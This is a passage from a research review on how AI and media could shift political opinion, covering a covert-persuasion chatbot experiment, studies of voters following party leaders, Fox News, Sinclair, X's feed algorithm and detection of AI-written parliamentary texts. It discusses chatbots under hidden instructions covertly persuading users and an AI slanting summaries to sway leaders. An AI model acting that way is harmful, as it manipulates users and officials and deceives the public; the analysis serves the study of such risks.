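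Even the restrained instruction made people slightly more suspicious. On five-point scales, the covert group agreed more strongly than the ordinary group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13) or keep using it (by 0.14). Their stated trust in the chatbot did not detectably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

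Participants' continued use is weak evidence of what paying customers would do, because participants would have lost $4 a week by leaving. They may also have been unusually alert, since the consent form told them they might see persuasive information. In ordinary use, more people might miss the bias, but those who noticed it could switch to a competitor at once.

Arguing more forcefully would probably annoy users more. The researchers took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and had DeepSeek answer them again under the overt instruction. An AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases. Outsiders could also look for a hidden instruction by repeatedly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

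### How far the result applies

Covert persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be in a national election. People probably had weaker views on basic income than on abortion or a presidential candidate, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas, so party loyalty gave voters less reason to resist. The payments kept people talking, and the added news story and suggested questions steered more of them towards economics. Kalla and Broockman's results also suggest that an effect on a little-known policy would shrink in a contest between two parties.

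Other features of the experiment may have made the chatbot less persuasive than a determined company's could be. The researchers changed only the system prompt. They did not make the models more persuasive through post-training, which produced some of the largest gains in the British experiments, or direct the chatbot to biased sources. Participants had used it for only four weeks when the persuasion began, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive an assistant could be after someone had relied on it for years.

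Arguments for basic income were also easier to fit into a conversation than arguments against it. In the covert conversations, the chatbot moved opponents towards the policy by 0.057 SD and supporters against it by 0.022 SD. In the overt conversations, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. How far a company could covertly shift its users' views may therefore depend on how naturally its message fits into conversations about other subjects, as well as on how persuadable the users are.

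Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Unlike the campaigns in Chen and colleagues' calculation, a company with many millions of users would not have to pay for each conversation. But to have a much larger effect on those users, it would have to bring up politics more often or argue at greater length, and either would make the effort easier to detect.

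## Experiments on following politicians and parties

If voters support a policy because a leader they trust supports it, anyone who influences the leader can also influence those voters without talking to each of them. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) compares what three theories predict when a politician supports a policy that a voter opposes.

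| Theory | Does the politician lose the voter's support? | Does the voter's opinion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue voting | Yes | No |
| Persuasion by argument | Yes, unless the politician argues well | Only if the politician argues well |
| Position adoption | No | Yes |

Issue voters hold firm views on policies and judge politicians by them. According to the persuasion theory, politicians can win people over by showing that a policy serves those people's existing values. According to the position-adoption theory, many people defer to a politician's judgement, perhaps because they assume that a legislator knows more about the subject. Position adoption would make it much easier for an AI to influence the public through elites, because an AI that changed a leader's mind would not also need arguments that satisfied the public.

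Ordinary political events rarely show which theory is right. People who watched the debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, for example, tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance. His arguments might have convinced them, or they might simply have learned where he stood and followed him.

### Letters from state legislators

To separate these explanations, Broockman and Butler persuaded eight Democratic legislators in a Midwestern state to let chance decide what they wrote to their constituents. The researchers identified each legislator's four positions that were likely to be least popular in the district. They surveyed registered voters by telephone and dropped the few who already agreed with all four. The legislators then sent letters on official letterhead, taking positions only on issues where the recipient disagreed or had no opinion. A week later,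 the researchers asked for people's views again in an apparently unrelated telephone survey.

In the first experiment, in summer 2013, one legislator sent half the voters a letter with short arguments for his positions and sent the others nothing. In spring 2014, the other seven legislators sent voters one of three letters. A control letter described local achievements and took no position. A second letter stated a position and said in general terms that it would be good for residents. The third gave more substantial arguments for the position. For a state-run pension plan, for example, it cited the success of the existing scheme for government workers and argued that everyone who works hard deserves a stable retirement.

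The researchers scored disagreement as 0, no opinion as 50 and agreement as 100 (here converted from a scale of 0 to 1). Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Letter | Shift towards the legislator | Share who agreed | Share who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: short arguments, compared with no letter | 6.3 points* | +6.5 pp* | −6.0 pp |
| 2014: brief justification, compared with control letter | 3.9 points* | +4.5 pp | −7.1 pp* |
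| 2014: long justification, compared with control letter | 2.2 points | +3.2 pp | −3.5 pp |

The published shifts for 2014 may be too low. With this scoring, the shift should be half the sum of the rise in agreement and the fall in disagreement. This formula gives 6.3 points for 2013, which matches the published figure. For 2014, it gives 5.8 points for the brief letter and 3.4 for the long one, but the published figures are 3.9 and 2.2.

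By either calculation, the longer case did no better than the brief assertion, though it was not significantly worse. Some recipients may have skipped the arguments, so a good argument might still have persuaded those who read it. But the recipients who skipped them would still have changed their minds without considering the legislator's reasons, as the position-adoption theory predicts.

Legislators did not appear to lose approval by disagreeing with their constituents. In 2013, voters who got a letter stating positions they had opposed were 13.5 percentage points more likely to approve of the legislator than similar voters who got no letter. They may just have liked hearing from him, so the 2014 experiment included a control letter. Compared with that letter, taking an unwelcome position did not detectably lower approval, and the results rule out an average fall of more than about 3 points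 on a 0–100 scale.

These are intent-to-treat effects, and only a little over 60% of those asked in 2014 remembered receiving a letter, so the effect on people who read it was probably larger. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o had a larger effect, about 9 points, but the participants were paid and answered straight afterwards. The letters had to compete for attention with the rest of the post, and their effect was still there a week later.

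These results call for caution, partly because the follow-up survey reached only 33% of the original respondents in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The people it reached were somewhat older than those it missed. Only 20% of the 2014 control group had heard of their legislator, so many recipients had little reason to distrust the letter. The legislators also preferred not to mention their party. The experiments therefore measure deference to a little-known local representative, and a famous party leader might have a larger effect on supporters and a smaller one on opponents.

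Kuipers, in *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, suggests that politicians should feel emboldened to take principled positions that their constituents don't share. One letter is limited evidence for that advice. The study didn't send the same voters a later message attacking the legislator's position, as an election opponent might. Kennedy feared this kind of attack over Vietnam.

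### Following a leader in either direction

A party's supporters usually share many of its values, so their agreement with its leader may not be deference. Donald Trump had made both conservative and liberal policy statements, which made it easier to tell deference from shared values. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, used real statements of both kinds to see who would follow him in each direction. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him. A self-described conservative who moves left because Trump did is probably following him rather than a set of principles.

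A survey experiment gives everyone the cue, whereas in ordinary life inattentive people may never hear what the leader said. This may explain why the result for people who knew little about politics seems to contradict the polls on the budget deficit, where the best informed followed their party most.

Leaders may also affect what people do. In October 2021, researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements showing Trump's favourable comments about COVID-19 vaccines in Fox News interviews. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports an average of 103 extra vaccinations per county across 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in total. That would be roughly one vaccination per dollar, but the evidence is weak, because an increase at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the advertisements had no effect.

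Endorsements can also put people off. *Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments during the pandemic in which partisan endorsers often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement divided people, while neutral information often increased willingness and rarely divided them. A public endorsement reaches the leader's opponents as well as supporters, so if a campaign captured one party's leader, losses among opponents could offset some of its gains among supporters.

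Trust in a messenger translates only partly into support for the message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on an unfamiliar proposal for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Americans trusted a messenger from their own party more than 1 point more on a 0–10 scale than one from the other party, but their support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher when the messenger was from their own party.

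### Cues against information and arguments

Two experiments in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) tested whether people follow leaders blindly or still respond to facts about a policy once they know where their party stands. People seldom know much about policies, but those who learned what a policy involved were influenced at least as much by that information as by their party's position. Knowing that position did not seem to stop them from thinking about the policy.

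Bullock's results may be consistent with those from the letters. His participants knew they were in a study and may have read more carefully than people opening their post. Learning what a policy would do is also different from reading a politician's case for it. Together the experiments suggest that people can use information to resist a leader, but often don't have it or don't look for it.

A leader's position could also make supporters dismiss arguments for the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message.

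In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), learning a party leader's position changed people's views, but an argument against that position had about as much effect with it as without it. Suppose that supporters of a party rate a fuel tax at 50 out of 100. Learning that their leader opposes it lowers the rating by 6 points, while reading a good argument for it raises the rating by 4. If people weigh the two separately, those who get both will end at 48. If the leader's opposition makes them discount half of the argument, they will end at 46. The results resembled the first case. Rand says in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence". *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalysed the data and reached the same result.

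The leaders in this experiment only took a position. In real politics, friendly media would also give their supporters reasons to reject the other side's case. A leader might also attack the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist an AI they think is biased, which suggests that such an attack could work better than only disagreeing. But if this experiment's result holds for chatbots, personalised persuasion and influence through elites can work against each other. A chatbot could still move a party's supporters away from their leader's position, and a captured leader could not count on keeping them from hearing good arguments against it.

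### People with their own pay at stake

Most people have little to lose by agreeing with their party about a distant policy. *Party over Pocketbook* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) studied an issue on which people had a lot to lose. In spring 2018, Danish unions threatened a large strike over public employees' pay and working conditions. The organisation representing Denmark's 98 municipalities responded by announcing a lockout of 250,000 workers. Its chairman was a mayor from the centre-right Liberals, but a Social Democratic mayor took over the next day, as already scheduled. The study could therefore truthfully link the employers' side to either party.

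The survey covered public employees during the dispute, and 58% of them expected the outcome to affect them financially. Some employees answered four questions about the unions' demands without a party cue. Others first read that either the Social Democrats or the Liberals sided with the employers.

| Employees who vote for | No cue | Own party backs employers | Other party backs employers |
|---|---|---|---|
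| Social Democrats | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| Liberals | 70 | 66 | about 71 |

The figures are average support for the unions on a scale from 0 to 100. The Social Democrats' fall was clearly significant but the Liberals' was not, although the gap between the two cues was also barely significant for the Liberals. Slothuus and Bisgaard cite an American experiment on 48 issues in which a party cue made people about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with their party, but only about 3 points on issues where most people already knew the party's position. Despite the money at stake and the intense news coverage, the Danish cues were not obviously weaker.

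However, hardly anyone changed sides. Among Social Democrats, 32% gave consistently strong support to the unions when they read that the Liberals backed the employers, compared with 9% when they read that their own party backed them. Very few in either group supported the employers overall. The cue mostly turned uncompromising supporters of the unions into moderate ones. This could still matter, since a government may need only weaker opposition to get its way.

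### When people stop following

Influence through leaders may weaken if people learn who influenced the leader. Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, tested this by giving Americans news stories about a proposal to change taxes or privatise air traffic control. Some stories said that the reader's own party supported the proposal. Others also hinted that the party did so because of lobbying or campaign donations.

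In three experiments with about 5,000 people, the party's support for a policy raised readers' support by about 8 points on a 0–100 scale. A hint that lobbyists had influenced the party cut this effect roughly in half, whether or not the policy was typical of the party. Lobbyists friendly to the party were not clearly more acceptable to readers than hostile ones. Republicans trusted companies more than Democrats did, but a story that companies had influenced their party still reduced Republicans' willingness to follow it by 12 points.

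People who read the hint still expected the policy to have almost equally good results, so if they had used the cue only to judge whether the policy was good, they should have kept following it. They should also have dismissed the hint if they had followed out of pure loyalty. Robison explains their behaviour by describing them as "wary cooperators", who usually go along with their group but refuse when they suspect someone is taking advantage of them.

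In a fourth experiment, in September 2020, the hint made little difference. The party's backing raised readers' support by 12 points without the hint and 10 with it, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. Robison suggests that loyalty may have been stronger at the height of a presidential campaign, and that people may have already had firmer opinions on taxes. With all four experiments combined, the hint still cut the effect in half, but it may work least well during elections.

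Teaching people how loyalty can sway them may also weaken the effect of cues. In an experiment by Diogo Ferrari, summarised in National Affairs' *Changing Parties*, partisans were less influenced by a cue after reading that cues can lead people to support policies they would reject on reflection.

Some parties have less influence over voters than others. *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion* (Brader, Tucker and Duell, 2013) reports experiments in Poland, Hungary and Britain. Voters followed their party more if it was in opposition or had a consistent ideology. Older parties also seemed more influential, but this difference disappeared after controlling for whether they were in opposition and how consistent their ideology was. Governing parties have to compromise and sometimes fail, which can make it less clear what their support for a policy means. Anyone trying to influence the public through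 elites therefore faces a trade-off, because the parties best able to lead opinion are often not the ones that can make policy.

### If people knew that an AI was involved

None of these studies tests a leader whose position came from an AI, so what follows is inference. If voters saw the AI as a tool of the company that built it, they might react as Robison's readers did to lobbyists. Revealing the AI's role might then cut the leader's influence on the issue by about half, and perhaps by less during an election. Supporters who liked the company might be just as suspicious as those who did not.

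But people might see the AI as an expert adviser. In two of Robison's experiments, some readers learned that their party had consulted experts and the public before taking its position, and this generally made them more willing to follow it. A minister who announced that an impartial AI had compared every option might therefore gain support. The public's reaction would depend on whose interests people thought the AI served, and supporters of different parties might disagree about that.

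Suspicion can protect people only if they know about the influence. A minister may not realise that an AI assistant has slanted its summaries, and so could not disclose it. The public would then hear the resulting position as the minister's own, with no suspicion to weaken its effect.

### The untested first step

The legislators in the letter experiments were already working for the policies they wrote about, so they could presumably have defended them to constituents. A leader an AI had persuaded to change position might defend the new one less well, or might have to explain the change to colleagues, donors and journalists. Some colleagues might publicly refuse to follow, and supporters would then receive conflicting cues. Broockman and Butler also expect that competing messages could change their results, and that people may defer less on moral questions or issues they care about personally.

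The survey experiments measure opinions soon after giving the cue, so they can't show how long its effect lasts, and people who agree with a party's new line may not vote on it. Real reversals by parties, including some in Denmark, provide evidence of what happens when a cue comes through the news instead of a questionnaire.

Even a good measure of how far people follow leaders would cover only part of the elite route, because the effect on the public also depends on how likely an AI is to change a leader's position. If an AI had a 10% chance of changing a legislator's position, and a letter announcing the change would move its recipients by 5 points on average, the expected shift among recipients would be half a point. Broockman and Butler's results make 5 points a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments provides a basis for the 10% figure.

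## Real-world changes by parties, media owners and platforms

Real-world changes by parties, broadcasters and platforms are harder to interpret than experiments. A party may drop a policy because its voters are already turning against it, and many people who watch a conservative channel were already conservative when they started watching.

Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that affect some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Suppose that support for a tax rises by 12 points among voters whose party has just endorsed it and by 4 points among everyone else. Something other than the endorsement probably raised support by 4 points in both groups, so the estimated effect of the endorsement is 8 points. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if support would have changed equally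 in both groups without the endorsement.

### Parties that reverse their position

Parties seldom reverse their position on a major issue, and when they do, researchers rarely have a survey from just before. In early 2010 the Danish political scientist Rune Slothuus expected the financial crisis to force parties to propose welfare cuts, so his team asked a panel of citizens about several possible cuts. Two of these cuts soon became government policy. The centre-right government had repeatedly denied that it would shorten unemployment benefits, but in May 2010 it agreed with the Danish People's Party to halve the maximum period from four years to two. It had also ruled out changes to a popular early retirement scheme until 1 January 2011, when the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen of the Liberals, proposed abolishing it.

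Slothuus and Bisgaard report in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* that, on both issues, supporters moved towards the new policy by around 15 percentage points compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the averages, converted here to a 0–100 scale. Support for shorter benefits rose from 57 to 71, and support for ending early retirement from 69 to 87. In Robison's survey experiments, a party's backing raised support by about 8 points. The Danish figure may be higher because people heard their party defend the policy for weeks, while Robison's participants read one news story.

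On average, these voters already leaned towards both cuts at the start, so neither case shows a party persuading its supporters to back a policy most of them opposed. Slothuus and Bisgaard did find, however, that some opponents of the cuts came to support them.

Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev (2012), in *Politiske partier som opinionsledere* ("Political parties as opinion leaders"), followed what appears to be the same panel for longer. Among voters of the two governing parties, support for shorter benefits rose from 57% in April 2010 to 74% in June and stayed high until the last survey in November 2011. The effect of talking to a persuasive AI had nearly disappeared within ten months, but that was after a single conversation, whereas the Danish parties' supporters kept receiving the cue as the parties defended the cut and made it law that December.

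For unemployment benefits, the timing makes it less likely that the parties simply foresaw where their voters were heading. Opinion was stable between February and April, and the surveys on either side of the reversal were less than two months apart. The researchers interviewed the same people each time, so the shift was not just a result of the parties gaining and losing voters. If worry about the public finances had caused it, other parties' voters should have moved as well, but they didn't. The evidence on early retirement is a little weaker, because the previous survey was more than six months before the speech.

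In Norway, by contrast, the same comparison gave no clear evidence that voters followed their party. The government proposed a national ban on street begging in January 2015, including penalties for people who helped beggars. After two weeks of fierce public criticism, the Centre Party withdrew its support. *Do Voters Follow?* (Nordø, 2020) found that the party's voters became 9.6 points less favourable to a ban on a 0–100 scale. Voters of the two parties that still wanted the ban also became less favourable, by 6.9 points, and the difference of 2.7 points could easily have arisen by chance. The public debate probably changed both the party's position and the voters' opinions.

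The sample included only 71 Centre Party voters. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so the party could have had a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as the effect in Denmark.

### Which voters follow

In December 2020, Finland's government of five centre-left parties decided to end the "retirement tube", which let older workers who lost their jobs draw extra unemployment benefit until they retired, and to raise the school leaving age from 16 to 18. More than 70% of the government's voters had opposed the first reform, while more than 75% supported the second. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa had happened to ask people about both reforms that September, and they questioned 1,701 of the same people again in February 2021 (*Putting partisan influence into political context*, 2023). The table shows how far the average answer moved on a four-point scale.

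| Reform | Government voters | Opposition voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the retirement tube | +0.41 | +0.13 | 0.28 |
| Longer schooling | +0.23 | −0.03 | 0.26 |

Each difference equals about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. Nearly a third of the government voters who had opposed ending the retirement tube came to support ending it.

Voters who felt close to their party shifted more than other voters on the unpopular reform, by 0.45 against 0.21, but less on the popular one, by 0.21 against 0.41. Nemčok and colleagues suggest that loyal voters work harder to justify a decision they dislike, but have usually already heard about their party's popular plans. Someone who captured a party's leadership could therefore expect its most committed voters to be the first to accept an unwelcome policy.

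This evidence has two problems. The researchers asked how close people felt to their party only after the decision, and voters who hated the reform may have felt less close by then. The February questionnaire also told everyone that parliament had approved the reforms, so some people may have accepted them because they were settled, and part of the cue came from the questionnaire.

### How opponents respond

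When a party reverses its position, other parties can attack the change. In Denmark, the left-wing parties campaigned against the retirement proposal, and support for cutting the scheme among their voters fell from 34% in June 2010 to 24% a year later. The government had won over its own voters but increased opposition among left-wing voters, so opinion in the country as a whole moved less than 15 points.

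Later in 2011 the left won power, and a coalition partner pressed it into carrying out much the same retirement reform. This time support among the left's own voters rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Slothuus and colleagues note that the centre-right had announced its reversal boldly, whereas the Social Democrats were apologetic about theirs. They add that welfare cuts may appeal less to left-wing voters. But in 2005 Social Democratic voters had followed a new leader who proposed trimming the same scheme, so the manner of the reversal probably mattered.

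### A new television channel

In 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers were Republicans, compared with 26.2% of non-viewers. This difference can't show how the channel affected its viewers, because Republicans had more reason to watch it.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) avoided the problem by comparing towns instead of viewers. Fox News started in October 1996 and had to persuade each cable company to carry it, often in place of another channel. Whether a town got it depended largely on when its cable company signed a deal. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband's affiliates offered it in 32.5% of their towns, while affiliates of Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox News than in towns that didn't.

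The towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not been drifting to the right before they got it. Having the channel did not predict how a town's vote had changed between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News had barely covered, so the channel seems to have affected people's general political outlook as well as their view of George W. Bush. Some of the gain came from higher turnout.

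Most people in these towns never watched the channel, so its effect on viewers must have been larger than its effect on the towns as a whole. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer. The estimate rises to 11% to 28% when they count only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. They put the national effect at about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

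*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found a serious error in the original data. Nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group, which were supposed to lack Fox News in 2000, did have it. With corrected data, the earlier method still gives a Republican gain (0.26 to 0.36 points).

By 2008 nearly every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used another source of chance variation, its channel number. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and Fox News might be channel 25 in one area and channel 65 in the next, depending on which slots were free when it joined. A typical difference in position added 2.5 minutes of viewing a week and 0.3 percentage points to the Republican vote share among the people whose viewing it changed.

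That is a surprisingly large effect for 2.5 extra minutes of viewing. But the 2.5 minutes is an average, so one person in 24 could have watched for an extra hour while the rest watched no more than before.

Martin and Yurukoglu checked whether cable companies had given Fox News a lower channel number where more people already wanted to watch it. Satellite subscribers all see the same national channel list, and they did not watch Fox News more in areas where its cable number was low. Nor had those areas voted more Republican in 1996. The researchers found no clear effect for the rival channel MSNBC, though their estimate was imprecise.

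They then modelled how people choose channels and how their views change as they watch. The model implies that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel gained viewers and moved to the right. The 2008 figure is much less certain than the 0.3 points, because the researchers observed the effect of small changes in viewing and the model extrapolates from them to a country without the channel.

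### A new owner

A new owner can change the news coverage of a station that people already watch and trust. Sinclair Broadcast Group, the second-largest owner of local television stations in the United States, bought a group of stations in September 2017. Those stations then spent about a quarter more of their news time on national politics, mostly at the expense of local politics, and their language moved to the right compared with other stations in the same markets. Viewers do not seem to have wanted this, since The Journalist's Resource reports that viewing fell significantly in Democratic-leaning areas and rose only slightly in Republican-leaning ones.

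Researchers disagree about how Sinclair affected votes. Miho (2023) compared areas before and after the company began slanting its news in the run-up to the 2004 election. By 2012, exposure had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 2.5 percentage points, and the effect was about twice as large in 2016 and 2020. Levendusky studied the stations that Sinclair bought between 2008 and 2018 and found that people living near one approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate.

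But Sinclair chooses where to buy stations, and may prefer places that are already becoming more conservative. To account for this, Mateen and Romero (2024), in *Something Biased This Way Comes*, used Sinclair's failed attempt to take over another large station operator. They found that Sinclair's arrival made Republicans more likely to win House seats but worsened the party's performance in presidential elections. It is therefore unclear whether Sinclair helps or hurts Republicans in presidential elections, though the change in what its stations broadcast is much better established.

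### A different feed

A platform can change what millions of people see without buying anything. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and one that an algorithm selected and ordered, which included some posts from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the experiment, which 4,965 people completed.

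About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic one.

| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities matched Republicans' (such as inflation, immigration and crime) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |

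The algorithm moved people in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations across all the policy and current-events questions combined. Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot had moved views on basic income by 0.034, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

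When users switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, their political views did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by whom people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, which made up 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch to the chronological feed. This may be why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect when it switched users off the algorithm. If so, a platform could favour one side for a few weeks, restore the old settings and leave a lasting effect.

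The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The experiment included only fairly active users of one platform.

The study also does not show that anyone at X intended the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, so a system built to hold people's attention might favour conservative posts as a side effect. An earlier study found that the feed already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

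Deliberately ranking posts to influence people may have a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues describe another recent experiment, in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, which X's own algorithm had not done.

### Choosing what people think about

The change in priorities on X is an example of agenda-setting. By making some issues seem more important, it can change political choices without changing anyone's view of any policy. Suppose a voter rates the government 70 out of 100 on schools and 30 on crime. If both issues matter equally to her, her overall rating is 50. After a month in which her feed is full of crime stories, crime counts for three-quarters of her judgement and her overall rating falls to 40. This can happen even if every story is true and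 her ratings on schools and crime stay the same.

This power is hard to measure because editors also follow their audience, and cover an issue more when people are already talking about it. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) solved this problem with an experiment on 48 mostly small American news outlets. A few outlets at a time agreed to write about the same policy area in a week the researchers picked at random. The articles increased Twitter discussion of that area over the week by some 13,000 posts, or about 63% of a normal day's volume. That is a rise of roughly 9% for the whole week, which is still a lot for a handful of small outlets, although people who post about politics are not typical of the public.

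Agenda-setting can also affect officials. *The Effect of Media on House Elections in the US* (2025) cites research finding that Sinclair's presence had negative effects on local crime coverage and the police response to crime. When a station stops covering a local problem, the officials responsible for dealing with it may feel less pressure to act.

### How much competition limits these effects

In most of these cases, rivals were free to respond, so the measured effects reflect some of their responses. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the cable news channels could influence elections substantially more if one owner controlled them all. If a few AI companies or platforms supplied most people's news, the market would be closer to single ownership than cable was in 2000.

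Where parties compete, influencing one side's leaders may divide a population more than it shifts the average, since the Danish reversals and X's algorithm mainly moved people who were already sympathetic. Moving nearly everyone would probably require influencing leaders on several sides. Slothuus told Aarhus University that agreement among Denmark's parties helped explain why the public backed COVID-19 restrictions so widely. But there was no comparison group, and the parties may have found it easy to agree because the restrictions were popular.

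## Studies of AI use by politicians, officials and journalists

Many people change their views when a party, a broadcaster or a platform changes its position. To exploit this, an AI would first have to influence the people who decide those positions. It could slant the drafts and summaries it writes for them, try to persuade them directly, or give them a false picture of what the public wants. Researchers have studied AI drafting and fake public opinion much more than direct persuasion of politicians.

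### AI text in parliaments and press releases

Politicians rarely say when they have used AI, so researchers look for traces of it in the texts politicians publish. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish parliament, all from 2021 or later.

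To build a detector, the researchers took 1,400 older texts from each country, written before chatbots were widely available. An AI model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary alone, which gave them human and AI versions of the same material. They trained a simple program on both. It scores each word and pair of words by how typical of AI it is, then adds up the scores. The program correctly classified 95% of UK paragraphs and 97% of Swedish paragraphs that it had not seen in training.

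| Share of texts the program flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The researchers also searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and found no text that disclosed the use of AI.

Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot for this work in 2021, so the flags from that year are almost certainly false alarms. False alarms are very rare for whole texts but more common for paragraphs. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports 243 UK texts with AI-assisted content. If the 2021 error rate applied throughout, about 100 of those would be false alarms. The error rate may also have grown after 2021. The share of UK texts with a flagged paragraph had already reached 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only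 at the end of that November. Political vocabulary changes, so a detector trained on old texts may make more mistakes on new ones. But a growing error rate is unlikely to explain all of the rise to 15.5%.

Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, used one sign of AI writing, em dashes (long dashes) with no spaces around them, to study 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Chatbots often use these dashes, whereas most keyboards have no key for them and American news style puts spaces on both sides. Between 2021 and 2024, 13% to 15% of releases contained at least one unspaced em dash, compared with 25% in 2025. Among the 224 offices that published in every year, the dashes became almost twice as frequent between 2024 and 2025, so new members do not account for the whole rise.

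The rise could also reflect the new Congress and administration that took office in January 2025, or new staff with different writing habits in existing offices. It was about equally large among Democrats and Republicans, which makes the change of party control a less likely cause. Czuma also calls the link with AI exploratory, because the data failed a quality check set in advance. Too many releases still contained a dash from the line that gives the place of publication, but these dashes were most common in 2021, so they cannot explain the later rise. The method can't be used to identify which releases AI helped to write, or how many.

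The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome, for its article *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo", listening to other politicians' speeches for the phrase "I rise to speak" as a sign of AI use. PoliticsHome counted the phrase 601 times in the UK Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. This is weak evidence of AI use because the count fell between 2023 and 2024 while chatbots were spreading, and an election interrupted the 2024 session and brought in many new MPs.

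*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 US candidates. It found that detectable AI content increased significantly during the election cycle, and that campaigns often didn't disclose that they used it.

### What surveys of AI use measure

Surveys can cover AI use that may leave no trace in a published text. In early results from a 2026 survey of parliaments, 88% reported using AI, according to *Implementing AI in parliaments* by the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments. But the figure counts institutions, so a parliament that only transcribed debates with AI could count the same as one whose members all used it to prepare for votes. The IPU also reports that members and staff often use unapproved tools without declaring it.

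YouGov polled more than 100 British MPs about their attitudes to AI rather than their use of it. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. None of these figures shows what share of legislators rely on AI, or what they rely on it for.

More is known about public employees. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 of them in ten countries in March 2025. Overall, 68% had used generative AI at work. In Britain 55% had, up from 22% in 2023. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents. Supervisors used it more than other staff (77% against 62%). In the EU countries, 65% of employees had used generative AI, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI, so many were presumably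 using tools their employer had not chosen.

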